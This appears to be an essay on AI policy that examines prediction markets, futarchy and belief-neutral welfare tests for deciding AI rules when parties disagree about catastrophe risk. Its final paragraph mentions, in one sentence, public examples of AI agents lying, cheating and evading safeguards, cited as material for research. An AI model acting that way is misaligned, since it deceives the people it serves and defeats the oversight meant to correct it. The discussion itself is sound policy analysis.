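A deposit held abroad is harder for a state to back out of. When Iran and the United States settled the hostage crisis in 1981, they put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims, and Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The claims tribunal paid awards from it for years, but Iran eventually stopped refilling it, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its promise. Rivals who want an AI deposit to bind a state should therefore have a third country hold the whole sum from the start.

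## Using prediction markets to inform or decide AI policy

A regulator could use a prediction market instead of choosing between the cautious party's estimate of 20% and the confident party's 1%, because trading would combine the two into one price. The usual contract pays 1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise, and people often read its price as the probability of the event. But if traders keep different priors, the price also depends on how much money each side has and how willing it is to take risks.

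### How a price forms when traders disagree

Suppose a contract pays 1 if an AI system causes more than $10 billion of damage within ten years. Traders who put the chance at 1% have 90% of the money in the market, and traders who put it at 20% have the other 10%. All of them get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of their wealth. Someone who believes p and faces a price of m then stakes this fraction of their wealth:

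(p − m) / (1 − m) on the event, if p is above m

(m − p) / m against it, if p is below m

At a price of 2.9%, the cautious traders stake 1.8 of their 10 units and the confident traders stake 59 of their 90. Each of these sums pays for 61 contracts, so supply equals demand. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give a short proof that with such traders the price is always the average belief, weighted by wealth:

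0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Nobody in this market believes 2.9%, and the figure would change if a rich sceptic joined, even if he knew nothing new.

The price also equals the average belief only in a special case. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) considers traders who care only about their expected winnings and therefore stake everything they have. The price then equals the share of the money held by traders whose estimate is above the price. In the example this is 10%, more than three times the average belief. From a price of π, an observer can conclude only that the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π². For a price of 10%, this range is 1% to 19%.

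The next table shows the price for three attitudes to risk. The last row uses a standard formula for traders three times as risk-averse as those in the first example.

| Traders' attitude to risk | Price if cautious traders believe 20% | Price if they believe 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 10% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Three times as risk-averse | 1.7% | 2.4% |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had described the worst case, since few people bet everything they own. When they assumed moderate differences of belief and ordinary risk aversion, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief. They also checked real markets. On the eve of the 2004 American election, a contract on George W. Bush winning cost 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of people thought he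 was the likelier winner. The average belief consistent with both figures was between 54% and 59% under every set of assumptions they tried.

That is a good defence of election markets, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that prices are less reliable near 0 or 1 and when people's beliefs differ widely. Both conditions hold for AI catastrophe. In the table, the same beliefs produce prices from 1.7% to 10%.

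Markets on distant events also tie up traders' money for years. A confident trader who sells the ten-year contract at 2.9% ties up 0.97 for a decade to earn 0.03. If traders could earn 3% a year elsewhere, he would sell only at a price above 26%, and a cautious trader would buy only below 15%. They would never trade with each other, even though one's estimate of the probability is twenty times the other's. An exchange can largely solve this by paying interest on the money it holds. Otherwise, people who think a price is too high have little reason to correct it, much as when they cannot sell a share short.

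### How money moves to better forecasters

A market can improve on its traders' initial average if it settles many questions. In the logarithmic example, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p / m if the event occurs and by (1 − p) / (1 − m) if it does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, with shares of wealth in place of prior probabilities. The cautious traders' share of the money rises from 10% to 69% if the $10 billion incident occurs and falls to 8.2% if it does not.

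Over a series of questions these changes multiply. Suppose the two groups bet on ten unrelated events and always estimate 20% and 1%:

| Result | Cautious traders' share of the money | Price of the next similar contract |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | 10% | 2.9% |
| None of the ten events occurs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Two of the ten events occur | 89% | 18% |

Economists call this process *market selection*. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that inaccurate forecasters eventually lose their wealth to accurate ones if all traders discount the future at the same rate. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, reached a similar result for complete markets, where people can trade on every outcome that matters to them. They also showed that the result can fail in incomplete markets, which would include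 any market without a useful contract on extinction.

Market selection, in which mistaken traders lose money to more accurate ones, may also be too slow to help a regulator. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) calls the process "excessively slow" for investors who are wrong about economic growth, and finds that slight differences in patience or risk aversion can let a persistently mistaken investor dominate.

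The traders who win can also be wrong. If such events occurred 8% of the time, the cautious traders in the example would end up with all the money and the price would settle at 20%. If they occurred 5% of the time, the confident traders would win and the price would settle at 1%. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Kets, Pennock and colleagues, found that the price is more accurate when traders risk only a small part of their wealth on each question. In a simulation, two traders believed the probability was 30% and 80% when it was actually 60%. With large stakes the price went to 80%, but with small ones both traders survived and the price stayed close to 60%.

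### A catastrophe that happens at most once

Market selection, the process by which money moves to the more accurate traders, cannot work on extinction, because anyone who bet on extinction could never collect. As long as people are still trading, extinction has not happened, so traders who were confident of survival will have gained at the expense of cautious ones, even if the danger was high and humanity survived by luck.

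Markets on questions that settle sooner can partly substitute for a market on catastrophe. Suppose a contract on a serious AI incident by 2030 trades at 30% and both parties accept that figure. The cautious party puts the risk of catastrophe at 41% if the incident happens and 11% if it does not, which averages to 20%. The confident party's figures are 2.4% and 0.4%, which average to 1%. If the contract price rises to 60%, the cautious party's estimate rises to 29% and the confident party's to 1.6%. The parties share an estimate of how likely the incident is, but they still disagree about what it would imply for the risk of catastrophe.

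Forecasting questions that resolve soon are most useful for disputes about how fast AI will progress, such as when it will automate research or whether a model will fail a particular test. They are much less useful for judging whether a very capable AI would try to harm people. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about extinction.

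### Conditional markets and futarchy

A regulator usually wants to know what a rule would change, which the price in an ordinary prediction market doesn't show. A *conditional market* is meant to help estimate this. The exchange takes bets on an outcome but refunds them unless a stated condition is met, such as the adoption of a rule. If one market is conditional on adoption and another on rejection, their prices estimate the outcome in each case.

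Hanson, in *Futarchy*, proposed governing a country this way. Voters would still decide what they want, through representatives who define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would decide how to get it. A proposal would become law when the market "clearly estimates" that it would raise expected welfare. Applied to a rule that requires a licence to train the largest AI models, the procedure would be:

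1. The legislature defines success, for example a welfare index in 2032 that is above its present level and counts deaths and damage from AI.
2. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays 1 for success. It will cancel one market if the rule passes and the other if it fails.
3. Traders bet until a fixed date. Since only one market will count, they can use the same money in both.
4. The rule becomes law if its market has a clearly higher price.
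5. The exchange refunds all bets in the other market, and in 2032 it pays the winners in the one that counted.

Suppose the cautious party sees a 60% chance of success with licences and 45% without, and the confident party sees 68% and 70%. With logarithmic traders, the prices depend on who has the money:

| Cautious traders' share of the money | Price with licences | Price without |
|---|---|---|
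| 10% | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| 20% | 66.4% | 65.0% |

The rule has the higher price if the cautious traders have more than about 12% of the money. Futarchy therefore settles the disagreement by weighting beliefs by wealth. Hanson justifies this by arguing that people who bet badly lose their money and, with it, their influence on the price. This is the selection argument again, and it is reasonable for policies whose results appear every few years but weak for a policy whose main purpose is to prevent something that has never happened.

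### Correlation and the effect of a policy

Even if all traders agreed, the two prices might not show the rule's effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight revived it in June 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight compares a conditional price to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels die less often. Those people are also richer and thinner, so the finding doesn't show that taking vitamin D would help.

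A licensing rule could easily have the same problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that secret government tests have found something alarming. The rule would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points either way, from 30% to 40% if the tests were alarming and from 80% to 90% if they were not. The government is 90% likely to adopt the rule if it has seen alarming results and 10% likely if it has not. Traders know all this except the test results.

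If the rule passes, traders can infer that the tests were probably alarming, so the contract for a world with licences is worth only about 50%, compared with about 78% for a world without them. A useful rule therefore appears to do great harm. The same effect may explain why participants in the adversarial collaboration saw no change in the risk if governments began to require tests.

Giving the market control of the decision does not necessarily solve this problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The coin whose contract has the higher price is flipped, and the exchange refunds bets on the other. A trader should pay more for coin B, because if others discover that it always lands tails, its price will drop and he will get his money back. Bolton Bailey set up this market on the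 play-money site Manifold, with the truth about coin B to be revealed a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the contest, in which traders bid coin B well above coin A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that result but attributes it to timing. In his view, prices are misleading only when information arrives between trading and the decision. He would announce the decision date in advance, decide immediately after trading, and let people who know what the decision-makers know trade. If it is unclear when to decide, the market can include "wait" as a third option. In the licensing example, officials who had seen the tests would trade before the decision, moving the prices to either 40% and 30% or 90% and 80%, both of which correctly favour the rule.

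This remedy suits a company board that can vote on the afternoon the market closes, but a legislature takes months to pass a law, and new models and incidents keep appearing in the meantime. Officials would also have to bet on what they learned in confidential briefings. If the price reflected only part of their information, traders would still treat the rule's success in the market as a sign that somebody knew something bad.

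### Randomising some decisions

Another fix is to make some decisions at random, since a random choice carries no information about secret tests. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues studied how to reward forecasters whose predictions influence a decision. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates their central theorem that forecasters have a strict incentive to report honestly only if the decision is random and every option has some chance of being chosen. It also describes an exception when people report simultaneously without seeing one another's answers, but the proof of this exception assumes a common prior.

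It matters a lot which bets the exchange settles. The next table uses the licensing example, where the true effect is a gain of 10 points.

| Arrangement | Price with licences | Price without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government decides every time | 50% | 78% | about −27 points |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and all bets count | 52% | 77% | about −25 points |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and only those bets count | 75% | 65% | +10 points |

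The third arrangement gives the right answer, but the exchange refunds every bet 95% of the time. To keep traders interested, it would have to multiply the stakes in the other 5% of cases. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the organiser to large losses.

They also make manipulation cheap. If bets count 1% of the time, a lab that would gain 50 million from defeating the rule could risk up to 5 billion on false bets and still break even on average. Honest traders could profit by betting against the lab, but only if they could find similar sums or borrow them cheaply for the 1% of cases in which bets count.

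The lottery may be the greatest obstacle for AI policy. Governments sometimes randomise, as Oregon did in 2008 when it allocated places in a public health insurance programme by lottery. A regulator could similarly choose at random which of many models get an extra month of testing. But a country adopts a licensing system once, and nobody should release a model that evaluators consider dangerous because it was picked at random.

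### The AI markets that exist

Four platforms are best known for questions about AI, and only two of them are real-money markets:

| Platform | What participants stake | Example of an AI question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | US dollars | Which company will have the top-ranked model? | The exchange |
| Polymarket | Dollar-linked cryptocurrency | Which company will have the top-ranked model? | Holders of a separate crypto token, if there is a dispute |
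| Metaculus | Reputation | When will somebody announce a general AI system? | The platform's staff |
| Manifold | Play money | Will AI wipe out humanity by a given year? | Usually the person who asked |

The questions most closely related to catastrophe are thus on the platforms where nobody loses real money by being wrong. In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported about $20 million of trading in AI prediction markets that month. That is far too little to restrain companies that borrow billions for a single data centre, and much of the trading was on which lab would lead a public ranking.

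Such rankings make markets easy to settle but are poor evidence about safety. The usual source was LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta reached second place there with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. Market rules also had to specify which of the site's settings counted, because the settings could change the order of the models.

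Vague questions lead to disputes. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that many news outlets called a suit, but the token holders ruled "no". Whether AI "caused" a cyberattack or a financial crash would be much harder to decide, and more money might depend on the answer.

Insiders are a more serious problem. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. An employee who knows a model's release date, or that it failed a test, can make the price more accurate by betting. But outsiders who suspect this will stop trading, for the reason given by the no-trade theorem. The employee may also profit from delaying the release or hiding the result. Bets can also leak secrets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading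 on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes insider trading on the site as rampant.

The platforms have tried to show that they can police insider trading themselves (Hong 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*; ABC News 2026, *'Survival is at stake'*). In October Kalshi examined a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary*). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). These efforts conflict with Hanson's remedy for conditional markets, which needs well-informed insiders to trade. A regulator could resolve the conflict by running a separate market where officials and lab staff may legally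 trade.

American law limits what the exchanges can offer. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act covers contracts on exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The act lets the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A contract on a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen could fall into that category, but one on a benchmark score would not. Several states also treat some event contracts as gambling under their own laws, and Stephanie reports that these states were still in conflict with federal regulators in October.

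### Whether anyone lets a price decide

No government or leading lab has publicly tied a decision about AI to a market price. Anthropic's thresholds, the law its chief executive proposed in November, the Paris Call and the US–China incident channel all leave decisions to companies or officials.

Governments have used forecasts as advice. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in the 2010s, and the British government set up an internal forecasting platform in 2020. Prediction markets also carry political risk. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East within a day or so of senators denouncing it as betting on terrorism.

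Futarchy is used mainly in cryptocurrency. The organisation MetaDAO adopts proposals when traders expect them to raise the value of a digital token. A token's value is easier to measure than national welfare, and traders see it every day. Even so, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can push up the price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers are still necessary.

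Rivals could use a price more modestly, to trigger a commitment they agreed on in advance. A price can react within minutes, whereas METR published its view of Anthropic's acceleration sixteen weeks late. But suppose two labs agree to pause when the price of a serious incident reaches 10%. Traders with 1 million between them believe the probability is 12% on average, and a pause would cost one lab 30 million. Under the wealth-weighted formula, that lab could push the price below 10% by betting slightly more than 200,000 as if the incident were impossible. Other traders could not be sure the lab was wrong, and so that they would profit by betting against it, because it knows more than they do about its own models. The labs would be safer if they banned their own trading, used the average price over several weeks, and let a high price trigger an outside evaluation instead of a pause.

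## Choosing policies without settling whose probabilities are right

A market price gives a regulator one number to act on, but traders and governments who disagree with it will go on disagreeing. A regulator can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing policies that make sense whether the risk is 20% or 1%. A regulator looking for such policies can go wrong by adopting whatever both parties favour, because the two may favour the same gamble for reasons that cannot both be right.

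### When agreement proves little

Welfare economists usually accept the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the principle ignores people's reasons. In his example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and habits to replace a way of life they consider backward. The others expect only a little extra traffic that will leave their traditions intact. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

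The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a lab and a ministry both favour releasing a powerful model. The lab wants AI to transform the economy and sees a 90% chance that this model will do so. The ministry wants stability and sees a 10% chance that the model will transform the economy. Each gains 1 if it gets the outcome it wants, loses 1 if it does not, and contributes 0.5 towards the release. Each expects a net gain of 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. But only one of them can get the outcome it wants, so together they will lose 1 whether or not the model transforms the economy.

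### Two ways to test an agreement

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a stricter version of the Pareto principle. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it, and there must also be a single belief, not necessarily held by anyone, that would lead all of them to prefer it if they shared it.

They illustrate this *no-betting condition* with two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two thirds and Bill at one third, so both expect to gain, but no shared probability would make the bet attractive to both. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company and sees a 90% chance of success. Barry sees only a 30% chance, but he agrees to invest $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. Agnes and Barry disagree even more than Ann and Bill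 do, yet they would still want the deal if both believed 90%, because Barry is willing to take a financial risk that Agnes wants to avoid.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a *belief-neutral test*. Under this test, a change is an improvement if it raises total welfare under each party's beliefs and under every weighted average of them, whether or not the parties themselves want the change.

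Their main example is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Each was 90% sure he was right, and the loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each therefore expected to gain $35. But the $100 would only move from one man to the other, so the bet would destroy $50 whichever belief an observer adopts.

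Under Brunnermeier and colleagues' test, the bet is therefore undesirable, whereas under the no-betting condition it merely fails to count as an improvement. The two differ because Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows some beliefs are distorted and so are willing to overrule people's preferences, while Gilboa and colleagues will not call a change an improvement if the people affected do not want it.

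The belief-neutral test also leaves many questions open. In another version of the story, one man suspects that the pillow is poisonous and that opening it would therefore benefit the public. The bet then raises total welfare under his beliefs and lowers it under the other man's, so the test cannot rank it.

### A delay and a reporting rule

Suppose a catastrophe would reduce the two parties' total welfare by 100. A proposed delay to the most advanced models would halve the risk but would itself reduce total welfare by 3. A proposed requirement that developers report serious incidents would cut the risk by a fifth but would itself reduce total welfare by 0.1. If the probability of a catastrophe is r, the delay changes expected total welfare by 50r − 3 and reporting changes it by 20r − 0.1.

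| Risk of catastrophe | Gain from the delay | Gain from incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (confident party) | −2.5 | 0.1 |
| 6% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 20% (cautious party) | 7 | 3.9 |

Incident reporting passes the belief-neutral test, and the delay fails it. A regulator needs to check only the two parties' own estimates here, because the gain changes linearly with the risk. A policy that passes at 1% and 20% therefore also passes at every probability in between.

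The delay can pass the no-betting condition if the cautious party pays its rival to accept it. Suppose the two would split the harm of a catastrophe and the cost of the delay equally. Without a payment, the cautious party expects to gain 3.5 and the confident party expects to lose 1.25. If the cautious party pays its rival 2, it expects to gain 1.5 and its rival expects to gain 0.75. Both would also accept these terms if they agreed that the risk was any figure above 14%. The delay still fails the belief-neutral test, because the payment does not change their combined expected payoff, which falls by 2.5 if the risk is 1%. The no-betting condition is therefore better suited to a treaty between rivals who can pay each other, and the belief-neutral test to a regulator who will impose a rule on both.

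Incident reporting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5%, so a lab that dislikes the rule could try to defeat it by claiming that the risk is 0.1%. Brunnermeier and colleagues let the planner exclude a belief that it knows to be wrong, but a regulator who could do this reliably would have little need for the test. The no-betting condition is less vulnerable to false statements about beliefs because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, an observer can work out from the payoffs alone whether a suitable shared belief exists.

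Sometimes the parties agree on the average risk, but each thinks its own is lower. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider motorists who all know the accident rate but each think that accidents happen to other people. None of them wears a seat belt, yet a seat-belt law passes the test. Labs that each consider their own methods the safest are in a similar position. Suppose five labs agree that one of their five models has a serious flaw, but each sees only a 5% chance that the flaw is in its own. An inspection costs 1 per model and saves 10 if it finds the flaw. Each lab expects inspecting its own model to save only 0.5, so it refuses. Inspecting all five costs 5 and saves 10, whichever model has the flaw.

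### Side bets and triggered pauses

A bet that only moves money between the parties cannot pass either test. Suppose the cautious party puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 20% and the confident party puts it at 1%. The confident party will pay 9 if the incident occurs, and the cautious party will pay 1 if it does not. By their own estimates, the cautious party expects to gain 1 and the confident party 0.9. But at any shared probability, their expected gains sum to zero, and an arbiter's fee of 0.1 would make the total negative. Bets on human survival fail for the same reason.

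Bets may still be worth allowing for their side effects. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that people who disagree have an extra incentive to gather information, and that information may benefit others. A prediction market on the results of safety tests could therefore pass the belief-neutral test if its forecasts were worth more than it cost to run.

A triggered pause can pass both tests. In the earlier example, pausing after a failed safety test costs the confident party 30 and is worth 50 to the cautious party. The confident party puts the chance of failure at 2%, and the cautious party puts it at 40%. If the cautious party pays 5 for the promise to pause, each party expects to gain by its own estimate, and both would still expect to gain if they agreed on, say, 12%. The pause also raises total welfare at every probability of failure above zero, as calculated earlier.

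Now suppose the pause is worth only 20 to the cautious party. The two can still agree on a price of 3, because the cautious party expects to gain 0.4 × 20 − 3 = 5 and the confident party expects to gain 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. But the cautious party gains on average only if the chance of failure is above 15%, and the confident party only if it is below 10%, so no shared belief would justify the deal. It amounts to a bet with a wasteful pause attached, since the parties would lose 10 between them each time the pause took effect.

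| Change | Both parties want it | Some shared belief would justify it to both | Total rises at every belief in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | yes | no | no |
| Side bet on an incident | yes | no | no |
| Delay, with a payment of 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Incident reporting | yes | yes | yes |
| Triggered pause worth 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Triggered pause worth 20 | yes | no | no |

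People who draft a contingent commitment can therefore ask whether the promised response would be worth its cost once the trigger has occurred, though they may disagree about that too. If the confident party thinks a failed test gives no information about danger, then under its beliefs a pause costs 30 and achieves nothing, and even the better of these two commitments fails the belief-neutral test.

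### Averaging the probabilities

Neither test tells a ministry what to do about a delay that one party opposes and nobody will pay for. If the ministry has to decide anyway, it might average the two estimates. *Linear pooling* takes the ordinary weighted average of the probabilities, which with equal weights is 10.5%. *Geometric* (or logarithmic) *pooling* multiplies the parties' odds together and takes the square root:

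√(1/4 × 1/99) ≈ 1/19.9, or a probability of about 4.8%

The delay breaks even at a probability of 6%, so the ministry would impose it under linear pooling and reject it under geometric pooling. The delay is justified only if the cautious party's estimate gets a weight of at least 26% in the linear average, or about 57% in the geometric one.

Each method has a technical fault. The linear average depends on whether updating comes before or after averaging. Suppose new evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the parties update first and the ministry then averages, it gets 30%, but if it averages first and then updates, it gets 37%. Geometric pooling gives 20% in either order, but it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the confident party said one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric average would drop from 4.8% to 0.05%, while the linear average would drop only from 10.5%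 to 10%. A party that wants to block a policy could exploit this sensitivity.

Both averages can also go wrong when the parties have private information. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains a few white balls and many black ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. A person would say odd only if he had drawn a white ball, because he would expect the other ball to be black. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white and that the number is even, although both people said odd was more likely.

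AI labs could mislead a regulator in the same way. Suppose a regulator and two labs all start at 1%, and each lab privately obtains a separate worrying result with a likelihood ratio of 5. Each lab reports 4.8%, so any average of their reports is also 4.8%. But the two results together have a likelihood ratio of 25, which puts the risk at 20%. The belief-neutral test has the same weakness because it considers only beliefs between those the parties report. Mongin notes that the problem in his example disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own, so parties should exchange evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

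Gilboa and colleagues add that if some parties are wrong, all of them might be, so their condition allows beliefs outside the reported range. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) develops the belief-neutral approach for a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs are misspecified.

Averaging is even harder when the parties also want different things. Mongin and others proved that a planner generally cannot combine people's beliefs and values into one consistent ranking that respects every unanimous preference, unless it copies one person's beliefs or values. The lab and the ministry that both wanted to release a model are an example. Averaging their beliefs gives a 50% chance of transformation, and averaging their values makes transformation worth zero, because one gains what the other loses. Each also loses 0.5 from the release itself, so the planner would reject a release that both want.

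That result is less damaging than it sounds, because their agreement was spurious. Gilboa and Schmeidler had shown with Dov Samet in 2004 that the conflict disappears if the planner respects unanimity only where people's beliefs agree. The planner can then average beliefs and values separately. They had in mind decisions that a country must make as a whole, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war. Whether to delay advanced AI is also such a decision.

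Compromise is easier to defend when people disagree only about values. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, study a dispute over how much to discount people's welfare for each year it lies in the future. Nicholas Stern recommends 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus 1.5%. Largely because of this difference, Stern's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is more than ten times Nordhaus's.

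Heal and Millner treat the two rates as ethical views that reasonable people can hold, and give both some weight. They find the most efficient way to share consumption between patient and impatient people, then derive the rate that the group as a whole would use. Impatient people consume more of their share early, so patient people's preferences count for more later. With equal weights and a common assumption about aversion to inequality, their formula gives a rate of 0.8% today, 0.56% in a century and 0.25% in three centuries, eventually approaching Stern's 0.1%. The same approach could help labs and governments that weigh future generations differently. It is less suitable for their risk estimates because, unlike ethical views, those can be factually wrong.

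### Deciding with a range instead of a number

A ministry could also express the disagreement as a range instead of one probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a CSET brief, recommends asking separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, and shows how to turn the answers into a range. The low end is *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the high end is *Plausibility*, one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars. Someone who extrapolated from the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

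People with very different probabilities may therefore agree about part of the evidence. Lohn considers one group that puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another that puts it at 25%. Both could have a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics think they have strong evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group thinks it has almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility would be about 50% for the sceptics and 99.8% for the concerned group. Lohn does not know whether the real groups hold these views, because nobody has asked them the extra questions.

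Combining several experts' ranges is no easier than averaging probabilities. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and know of no evidence against it, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead treat the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn concedes that there are several formulas, which sometimes give strange results, and that this is an important shortcoming.

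Policymakers who work with a range of probabilities also need a rule for choosing a policy. *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) reviews several such rules, because climate scientists have no agreed probabilities for how much the planet will warm. The most cautious rule, *maxmin expected utility*, calculates each policy's expected utility under the probabilities least favorable to it, and chooses the policy with the highest result. *Minmax regret* compares each policy with the best one for each possible state of the world, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Other methods give each probability distribution a weight and include an adjustable degree of aversion to not knowing which distribution is right.

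We can compare these rules by how much each would justify giving up for a delay that halves the risk. For the regret rule, we treat the two parties' estimates as the possible states of the world.

| Rule | Highest cost at which it accepts the delay |
|---|---|
| Belief-neutral test | 0.5 |
| Geometric average, equal weights | 2.4 |
| Linear average, equal weights | 5.25 |
| Minmax regret | 5.25 |
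| Maxmin expected utility | 10 |

The belief-neutral test gives the same limit here as the confident party's estimate, and the maxmin rule gives the same limit as the cautious party's estimate. Anyone who knows the proposed policy can therefore predict which rule each party will prefer. Labs and governments would find it easier to agree on a rule before they knew which policies it would be used to decide.

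A cautious rule is easier to accept when policies can be reversed. Heal and Millner describe a climate study by Woodward and Bishop that considered a catastrophic scenario and an ordinary one, and assumed that people could revise their policy in 2085. Under the maxmin rule, the best policy was to prepare for the catastrophe and change course later if it proved a false alarm. Similarly, a developer can easily end a delay in releasing a model, although it cannot recover the lost time.

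The no-betting condition may also need revision for parties that hold a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the original definition might be too narrow for such parties.

### What the opposed camps both support

The best-known attempt to find shared policies is a November 2025 essay in Asterisk Magazine. Its authors came from two camps that had each published a widely read forecast that April. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted gradual economic growth like that brought by earlier inventions.

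*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), supports several measures despite this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues would keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously, require developers to be transparent, and have independent auditors check them. They want governments to be able to track AI's progress, and they oppose letting AI improve itself repeatedly without monitoring. They also want to help AI's useful applications spread.

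They did not get there by averaging their forecasts. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology had explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views, and had noted that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

Joint support could be spurious. One camp might favour audits because it expects them to calm the public, and the other because it expects them to cause alarm. But audits and tracking mainly produce information, which is useful whether one puts the risk at 1% or 20%, provided it is easy to collect and can change a later decision. In this they resemble the incident-reporting rule. The ban on unmonitored self-improvement is more like a triggered pause, because a confident party may accept it expecting such self-improvement to remain impossible for years. The soundness of that agreement depends on whether monitoring would still be worthwhile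 once self-improvement was possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan later developed their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will adapt slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. Better defences against cyberattacks or epidemics would be useful whether the attacker was a person or an AI beyond human control. Many such measures should therefore pass the belief-neutral test, although resilience helps much less against a catastrophe that nobody survives.

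### If the cautious party is right

Policies that everyone can accept may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. If the true risk is 20%, incident reporting lowers it only to 16%. Adding the delay would lower the risk to 8% and raise total welfare by 5. If the true risk is 1%, adding the delay would reduce total welfare by 2.6. A government that adopts only belief-neutral policies therefore avoids a possible loss of 2.6 but risks missing a gain of 5.

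Waiting for evidence that everyone accepts could be just as dangerous. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different priors can agree on what remains. Reaching agreement this way is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Cotra thinks that applying standards this strict to AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed".

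She still hesitates to relax them, because if governments acted more readily on speculative arguments, she would expect them to ban vaccines before they adopted sensible rules for AI. She also thinks a scientific consensus could form much faster than it did on climate change, because researchers can already study thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. This is a reason to fund such research heavily, though the consensus may still come too late.

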